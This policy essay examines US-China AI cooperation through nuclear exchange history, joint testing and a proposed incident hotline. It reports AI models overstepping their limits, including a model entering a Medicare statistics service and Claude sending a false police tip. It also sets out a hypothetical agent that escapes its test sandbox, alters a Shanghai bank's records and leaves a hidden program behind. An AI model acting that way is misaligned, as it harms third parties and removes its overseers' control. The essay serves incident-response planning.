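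The lock was a good thing to share because it could be explained without explaining the bomb. Among AI methods, a reporting form or a general sandbox design can be separated from capability fairly well. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can't be, because the same training makes the model a better product.

### How the laboratory exchanges ended

In the 1990s the two countries tried something closer to the technical exchange that people now propose for AI. The State Department approved a programme of contacts between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in July 1994. Prindle, a project manager at the American laboratory Sandia, described the programme's first years in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Each side contributed its own work, and no American money went to China. Officials from six American agencies supervised the exchange.

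The scientists began with workshops to find common subjects. The Americans drafted a glossary of terms for protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and Chinese scientists reviewed it. In the summer of 1998, the two sides showed Chinese officials near Beijing how to guard a vault of nuclear material and detect any theft. Neither the glossary nor the demonstration would help anyone design a warhead. For the demonstration, China supplied the building, the material and the measuring instruments, and the United States supplied sensors, a computer to display alarms and the accounting software.

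Chinese scientists also had secrets to protect. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both countries record the ground vibrations from mining explosions, so that monitors would not mistake the explosions for nuclear tests. According to Prindle, the Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been.

The institute had reason to be careful. Hecker reports that Agnew took rock home from Lop Nur in 1982 so Los Alamos could study how the ground there carried vibrations. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew it. American visitors learned a great deal about a very secretive programme, though people in Washington usually discuss espionage in such exchanges as something China does to the United States.

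An espionage scandal ended the exchange. In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a modern American warhead. Three years later, a House committee led by Christopher Cox, which was investigating transfers of missile and satellite technology, extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. The Cox Report of 1999 concluded that China had stolen the designs of the most advanced American nuclear weapons. After the press reported the story, American agencies and Congress discouraged contact with Chinese weapons scientists, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the laboratories for several years.

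The exchange was probably not the source of the leak. The informant came forward a year before the joint workshops began, although Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, which defends the exchange, rejects the suggestion that contacts were uncontrolled, saying "elaborate controls" were in place from the beginning. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) at Stanford University criticized the Cox report's facts, evidence and inferences in *The Cox Committee Report*.

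However, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information about American warheads through espionage and had probably sped up its own work as a result. The panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information as a guide than copied American weapons. It also advised the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately because they might be valuable for safety, but Congress ignored this advice.

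Hecker complains that American agencies supervised the exchange so closely that the laboratories lost their best contacts with Chinese weapons scientists. Despite these controls, the programme still collapsed once an unrelated leak became a scandal. An AI exchange could fail in the same way. If someone stole a model's weights from an American company, members of Congress would want to know who had recently met Chinese engineers, even if the meetings had covered only glossaries.

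Later attempts to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. From 2003, the Chinese general in charge of the weapons programme asked the United States to state in writing that the past cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official responsible, could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The Cox Report had also hurt the Chinese scientists, because many people in China believed that their famous weapon designers had relied on stolen work. Organizers of an AI exchange could reduce the risk of similar disputes by recording after each meeting what each side had learned, while the people who could confirm it were still in their jobs.

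Some cooperation survived through civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped protect radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues. Hecker says the renewed contacts significantly improved security at China's civilian nuclear sites, but he does not know how much of the improvement reached military sites. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that official work on nuclear security has since stopped again. It held an unofficial meeting with Chinese experts near Beijing in July.

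Cooperation on civilian nuclear power is a less comfortable precedent for Americans. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes it as legitimate and useful to both countries, but acknowledges problems with intellectual property and the risk of military use. It says that China benefited "immensely" and that the United States could claim some credit if China wins the race in nuclear energy. According to Hecker, China is now building as much reactor capacity as the rest of the world combined. People who fear that China will learn more than the United States from an AI exchange can cite this precedent, although safety was only one part of the nuclear cooperation.

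They can also point to what Chinese scientists wanted. When Hecker tried to revive the laboratory exchange in 2004, the former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory said that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. The laboratory was more interested in basic science, where cooperation would help it improve at lower cost. Chinese AI researchers might attend a session on glossaries in the hope of a later one on training methods. American organizers should decide beforehand which requests they will refuse.

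### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The American government owned the weapons laboratories and classified their secrets, so officials could decide what to share with Moscow or Beijing. But private companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI models, which is why Anthropic could turn down the Chinese request for Mythos on its own authority. If Bessent promised to explain how OpenAI tests a new model for hacking ability, its engineers would have to supply the explanation, and the company might object that the method was a trade secret.

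The company would worry about competitors as well as China, because a method that the government passed to Chinese experts could also reach Google or Anthropic, whose staff might be in the same delegation. Companies will therefore be most willing to share what they have already published, which is safe but may tell the Chinese side little. Tests for nuclear misuse are an exception, because government laboratories hold the important knowledge and the old rules about classified information still apply.

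Officials also have less power to stop AI knowledge from spreading. Bucknall and colleagues cite data showing that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and that it kept that place through 2022, the last year with complete figures. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, but a good deal of safety research still passes between the two countries without any official dialogue. Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation. An official exchange is therefore dangerous only to the extent that it adds to these flows, and sharing an already published method adds almost nothing.

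The gap between the two countries is also smaller in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests by 1996 and the United States more than 1,000, so American scientists nearly always had more to teach. The best Chinese AI models are close behind the best American ones, so an American expert has fewer secrets that would surprise a good Chinese laboratory, and more reason to want to hear about its work. But a useful technique may also matter more when the race is close, because it could be enough to put the other side ahead for a few months.

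Nuclear safety devices lasted for years, whereas a method for testing AI may be out of date within months. This should make some secrets easier to share after a delay. A technique that drew the best performance from last year's models may be widely known by the time the delegations next meet, and the experts could then discuss it with little risk. The Chinese side might point out that the material was old.

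### Joint tests without China

Several governments already test AI models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has carried out three joint exercises.

After a trial in November 2024, the institutes examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led that work, and institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

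In July 2025, the same nine participants published tests of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. One group looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another at cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. UK AISI said the purpose was to improve testing methods.

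South Korea and Singapore have also worked as a pair to test whether AI agents could finish everyday jobs, such as customer service, without revealing confidential data (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026).

China is not on any of these lists of participants. The United States is also absent from the lists for the two 2025 exercises, although it sent a representative to the network's meeting that July, according to the Australian Department of Industry. American and British testers examined an OpenAI model together in December 2024, but Britain is a close ally, so that experience is of little use in working out how to test models with a rival.

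The joint exercises show that institutes can begin with subjects that reveal little. Bucknall and colleagues think international cooperation is especially useful for testing models in many languages, because no single country has all the speakers and cultural knowledge needed. The United States and China could start there. Each could give its own models the same low-risk requests in English and Chinese, such as for help with a fake investment scheme, and compare how often the models refuse. The testers could use free software such as Inspect, which the British institute has published, and no model would have to leave its developer's computers.

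Both countries would want to know about a gap between the two languages, since criminals can switch languages. The organizers would have to leave out political questions, where the two governments want models to behave differently. They would also learn whether they can agree on what counts as a refusal, which they need to know before comparing results on anything more dangerous.

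## What an incident channel would need from each agenda

Joint tests could take years to arrange, but the two governments have already accepted a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The channel, the only concrete mechanism they have agreed on, would draw on all three agendas. Officials would have to agree which events deserve a warning and describe them in terms the other side's engineers understand. The leaders who read the warning would also need some reason to believe it and not to retaliate.

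### What the governments have left open

Bessent's proposal in New York covered any situation "that rises up to a national security level from AI", eNCA reported. He did not say whose national security he meant, which matters because an accident in an American laboratory could do all its damage in China. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would report or what either should do after a warning.

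EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes a channel for serious incidents involving each country's own models. This makes the country that usually knows most about what went wrong responsible for warning the other. But it works badly for open-weight models. If a gang in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer would see nothing, so the victim's government also needs to be able to start the conversation.

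*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals communicate and so makes accidental escalation less likely. The channel has no enforcement or verification, and neither country gives up any AI capability by joining. Even the R Street Institute, which opposes signing any limit on AI, supports crisis management channels.

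*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the think tank IAPS, presents the most developed design. The channel would carry only technical facts about dangers the two countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Other mechanisms would handle attacks that one government blames on the other. Staff would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the line working.

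Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end of the channel with help from the testing centre now called CAISSI. The State Department already hosts a centre that exchanges messages about nuclear risks. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration. They wrote this soon after the May summit, before the two governments put Bessent and He Lifeng in charge of the dialogue.

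A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position on the line around the clock would take at least four full-time people, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If each shift had a technical expert and an interpreter, the American end would need about ten people. That is a modest number for a government but noticeable for a testing centre with a budget of $10 million a year.

### Which recent incidents would have qualified

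Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, endangering life or property badly enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao and Sun work, has suggested organizing the dialogue around three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two would fit Karson and Koh's definition fairly well. Systemic risks, such as job losses, mostly develop too slowly for an incident channel.

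None of the incidents that companies have disclosed this year clearly meets that standard. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam.

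The attack on Hugging Face is a more borderline case. It put nobody's life in danger, but the platform hosts models from both countries, and a Chinese developer would have wanted to know at once whether the intruder had altered any of its files.

A threshold based only on harm could miss dangerous incidents. If the model in the Medicare incident had instead entered a statistics service at China's health ministry, Chinese investigators would have found an intruder coming from an American company's computers. They could not have determined from a log of its movements whether an intelligence agency had sent it. Even if the model had damaged nothing, the incident would have been dangerous because it could have looked like an intelligence operation.

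A better rule would require a warning within hours for urgent harm. It would also require a notice by the next working day if an AI system entered the other country's government computers or critical infrastructure without authorization, even if it did no harm. The Chinese version of the Medicare incident would require a notice. A false tip to a Chinese police website probably would not, since sending a tip does not involve breaking in.

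Negotiators might not accept the second level at first, because it would cover many embarrassing but minor events. A small poll in ChinaTalk suggests where they could start. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials with experience of Chinese negotiations and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate twelve topics. Help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and misuse by non-state actors, were among the topics that scored best on feasibility and value together. But the former officials were pessimistic overall, and rated only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software as more likely than not to produce useful talks.

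A threshold helps only if a company notices what its model has done. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. Karson and Koh concede that domestic incident-reporting systems are underdeveloped in both countries, but they would open the channel anyway because waiting for mature systems could take too long.

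### Earlier hotlines and naval rules

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to hand urgent messages to a telegraph company's runner and hope that he went straight to the office. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) uses this story to explain why Washington and Moscow set up a direct link the following year. The link carried text, which gave leaders time to read messages carefully before answering. They used it during crises including the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

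In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made a further agreement to report nuclear accidents over their hotline and to give warning of planned missile launches. They had used the hotline for eight years before they specified in writing which accidents to report. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI, which might also include notice of major training runs. Notice of training runs would be much harder to negotiate, because it would reveal a company's plans to a competitor.

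The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with behaviour as well as communication. It barred American and Soviet crews from simulating attacks on each other's ships, and the two navies met every year to review incidents. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has pointed to it as a model for managing US-China competition, according to Ruhl. Godek and Elmgren propose that the AI dialogue also review incidents afterwards, when nobody is under pressure to make decisions. For drones, CNAS (2024) recommends standard signals, including one to show that operators have lost control, but acknowledges that successful confidence-building measures have been rare.

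The American record with China is much worse than the one with the Soviet Union. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days. When a US Navy aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered. Both accounts could be true, since the ambassador was using a different route. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, and his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

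Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Fortune (2023) that the problem was a fundamental difference in how the two countries see hotlines, not the equipment. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese leaders tend to see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make it safer for American forces to operate near China and so encourage them to do it. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call might waste. And Chinese officials below the top leadership have little authority to talk to foreigners until their leaders settle on a position, which can take days.

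The military line did work in the autumn of 2020. American officials learned, partly through Track 2 contacts, that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his counterpart to reassure him. Freeman and McFarland think the Chinese side welcomed the call because it believed American action might be imminent. This gives some hope for an AI incident channel, since a government whose banks are failing would also want to know what is happening. But Chinese leaders also had good reason to want an explanation in 1999, and they did not answer the phone.

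An AI channel could avoid some of these problems. The existing defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Karson and Koh, which would make it useless in most AI emergencies. They would put the new channel in civilian agencies, because China often suspends military contacts first. Freeman and McFarland favour a text line with a way to confirm that a message has arrived. A junior official could send that confirmation without speaking for China, and the Americans would at least know that someone had read the warning.

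Routine use should also help, though it guarantees little. The maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren take as their model had been running for more than twenty years when China suspended them in 2022. The South China Morning Post reported that they later resumed. A dispute over Taiwan could halt an AI channel in the same way, most likely when a misunderstanding would be especially dangerous.

### A hypothetical case: an American agent in a Chinese bank

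In this invented case, an American company is testing how well an AI agent finds flaws in banking software. The agent gets out of its test environment and reaches a real bank in Shanghai that uses the same software. The two governments have a working incident channel.

| Hours | Shanghai time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tuesday, 9 am | The agent alters the bank's records, and card payments stop. |
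| 1 | 10 am | The bank's engineers trace the intruder to servers in the United States. Officials in Beijing suspect American intelligence. |
| 2 | 11 am | In San Francisco, where it is Monday evening, an alarm alerts an engineer, who shuts the agent down. |
| 3 | Noon | The company phones CAISSI, and the duty officer sends Beijing a short text. |
| 4 | 1 pm | Beijing confirms receipt and says nothing more. The bank finds the server addresses from the text in its own logs. |
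| 6 | 3 pm | Payments stop again. |
| 7 | 4 pm | Beijing asks whether the agent left anything behind. The company finds that it had scheduled a program to run later, and sends the program's name. |
| 12 | 9 pm | Chinese leaders meet to decide how to respond. |

The text at hour 3 gives the time of the intrusion, the addresses of the servers and the changes the agent made. It also states that the company has shut the agent down and that no government agency was directing the agent. Karson and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel, and a rule against accusing the other government makes sense. But the rule must let a government admit that one of its own companies was responsible, since the warning is of little use without that admission.

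The shared-concerns agenda matters most at hour 3. If the governments had never agreed that such an event was serious, the duty officer might decide that a foreign bank's trouble with a private company did not threaten American national security. The company's lawyers might also advise it to say nothing until it knew more. To prevent this, the threshold has to include harm to the other country, and companies have to know in advance that they should call. The agreement also has to exclude some subjects. If the Chinese desk had spent the past six months reporting AI-written political rumours, the Americans might have stopped reading its messages promptly, and the Chinese desk might have lost interest in American messages.

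The two sides would need the results of a technical exchange by hour 6. Suppose the first message had said only that the agent was "contained". The company might mean that it had stopped the agent, while the bank's engineers might think that nothing harmful remained in their system. When payments failed again, the warning would look like a lie to cover a second attack. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing beforehand on a form with separate questions about whether the company has stopped the agent, whether it has cancelled the passwords the agent was using, and whether anyone has checked for programs the agent left behind. The company could answer "yes" to the first two and "not yet" to the third, and the bank would know to look for those programs.

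At hour 12, Chinese leaders know fairly well what the agent did, but not whether someone in the American government wanted it to happen. They have read reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos, so their suspicion is reasonable. They could order hackers to break into the company's computers to find out, or to destroy the agent. American officials would then see a Chinese state attack on a leading AI company and would have to decide how to respond.

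The security-risk agenda would provide rules for this moment. The governments might promise not to retaliate in cyberspace for 48 hours while the other side answers questions, and require the company to preserve its records. Each side could see whether the other had kept to the pause, which makes it more realistic than a promise never to describe a deliberate operation as an accident. Neither could check that promise, and neither would open its intelligence files to prove its innocence. The pause would still need the consent of military and intelligence chiefs, who do not report to Bessent or He. The short-lived hacking pledge of 2015 is a reason to expect slow progress.

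American officials would need some restraint too. Between hours 4 and 12 they receive one technical question and no sign of what Beijing intends. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* warns that American leaders may misread delayed replies, which can result from centralized Chinese decision-making. A president who took eight hours of near-silence as preparation for an attack might put American cyber forces on alert, and Chinese intelligence might notice.

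The governments could open the channel with a threshold and a form, and add rules on restraint later. With only the threshold and form, the people in this case would still get as far as hour 7, when the bank could remove the last of the agent's work. That would have been enough for every incident companies have disclosed this year, because none did lasting damage on a large scale. In a worse incident, the lack of rules on restraint would matter. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries now lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

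Even a well-run channel would be too slow to prevent the first damage. Ruhl imagines an AI system that seizes resources on the stock market and tries to break into critical infrastructure, leaving the two countries only minutes to act. People who have to wake a colleague and translate a form cannot respond that fast. The bank would still depend on its own defences for the first few hours. The channel would mainly help both governments understand what had happened.

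### Exposed weaknesses and false reassurance

A warning also gives information to a rival. In the bank case, China would learn that an American company's test environment had failed, and roughly how. If the message described the flaw the agent had used, Chinese hackers could try it against American banks with the same software, but omitting it would leave other Chinese banks exposed. A reasonable compromise would be to send the server addresses and a list of the agent's changes at once, and describe the flaw only after the software's maker had a fix ready. Chinese officials would dislike the wait, but the Shanghai bank could restart its payments without knowing the flaw.

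American supporters of the talks sometimes present this kind of exposure as a benefit. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to report as little as possible. The channel will be easier to sustain if each message contains only what the other side needs to limit the damage.

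One government could also use the channel to deceive the other. The Washington Times (2020) reported fears among American military and intelligence officials that a new crisis line with China could become a tool of attack or deception. A government might deliberately disable a power grid, then blame a malfunctioning agent in the hope of delaying the response. However, it could make the same claim publicly without a channel, and a detailed form would make the lie riskier because engineers could check each statement against their own records. Even if one fabricated accident passed that check, a third in the same year would be hard to believe.

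Another danger is that officials will assume that no warnings means no incidents. Suppose American companies notice and report half of all serious incidents within a day, and the government passes on half of those. China would then hear about only a quarter of serious incidents in time, and could conclude very little from a month without warnings. The two governments could reduce this danger by publishing what they require their companies to report, and by running a drill with an invented incident every few months, which would also show whether anyone answers.
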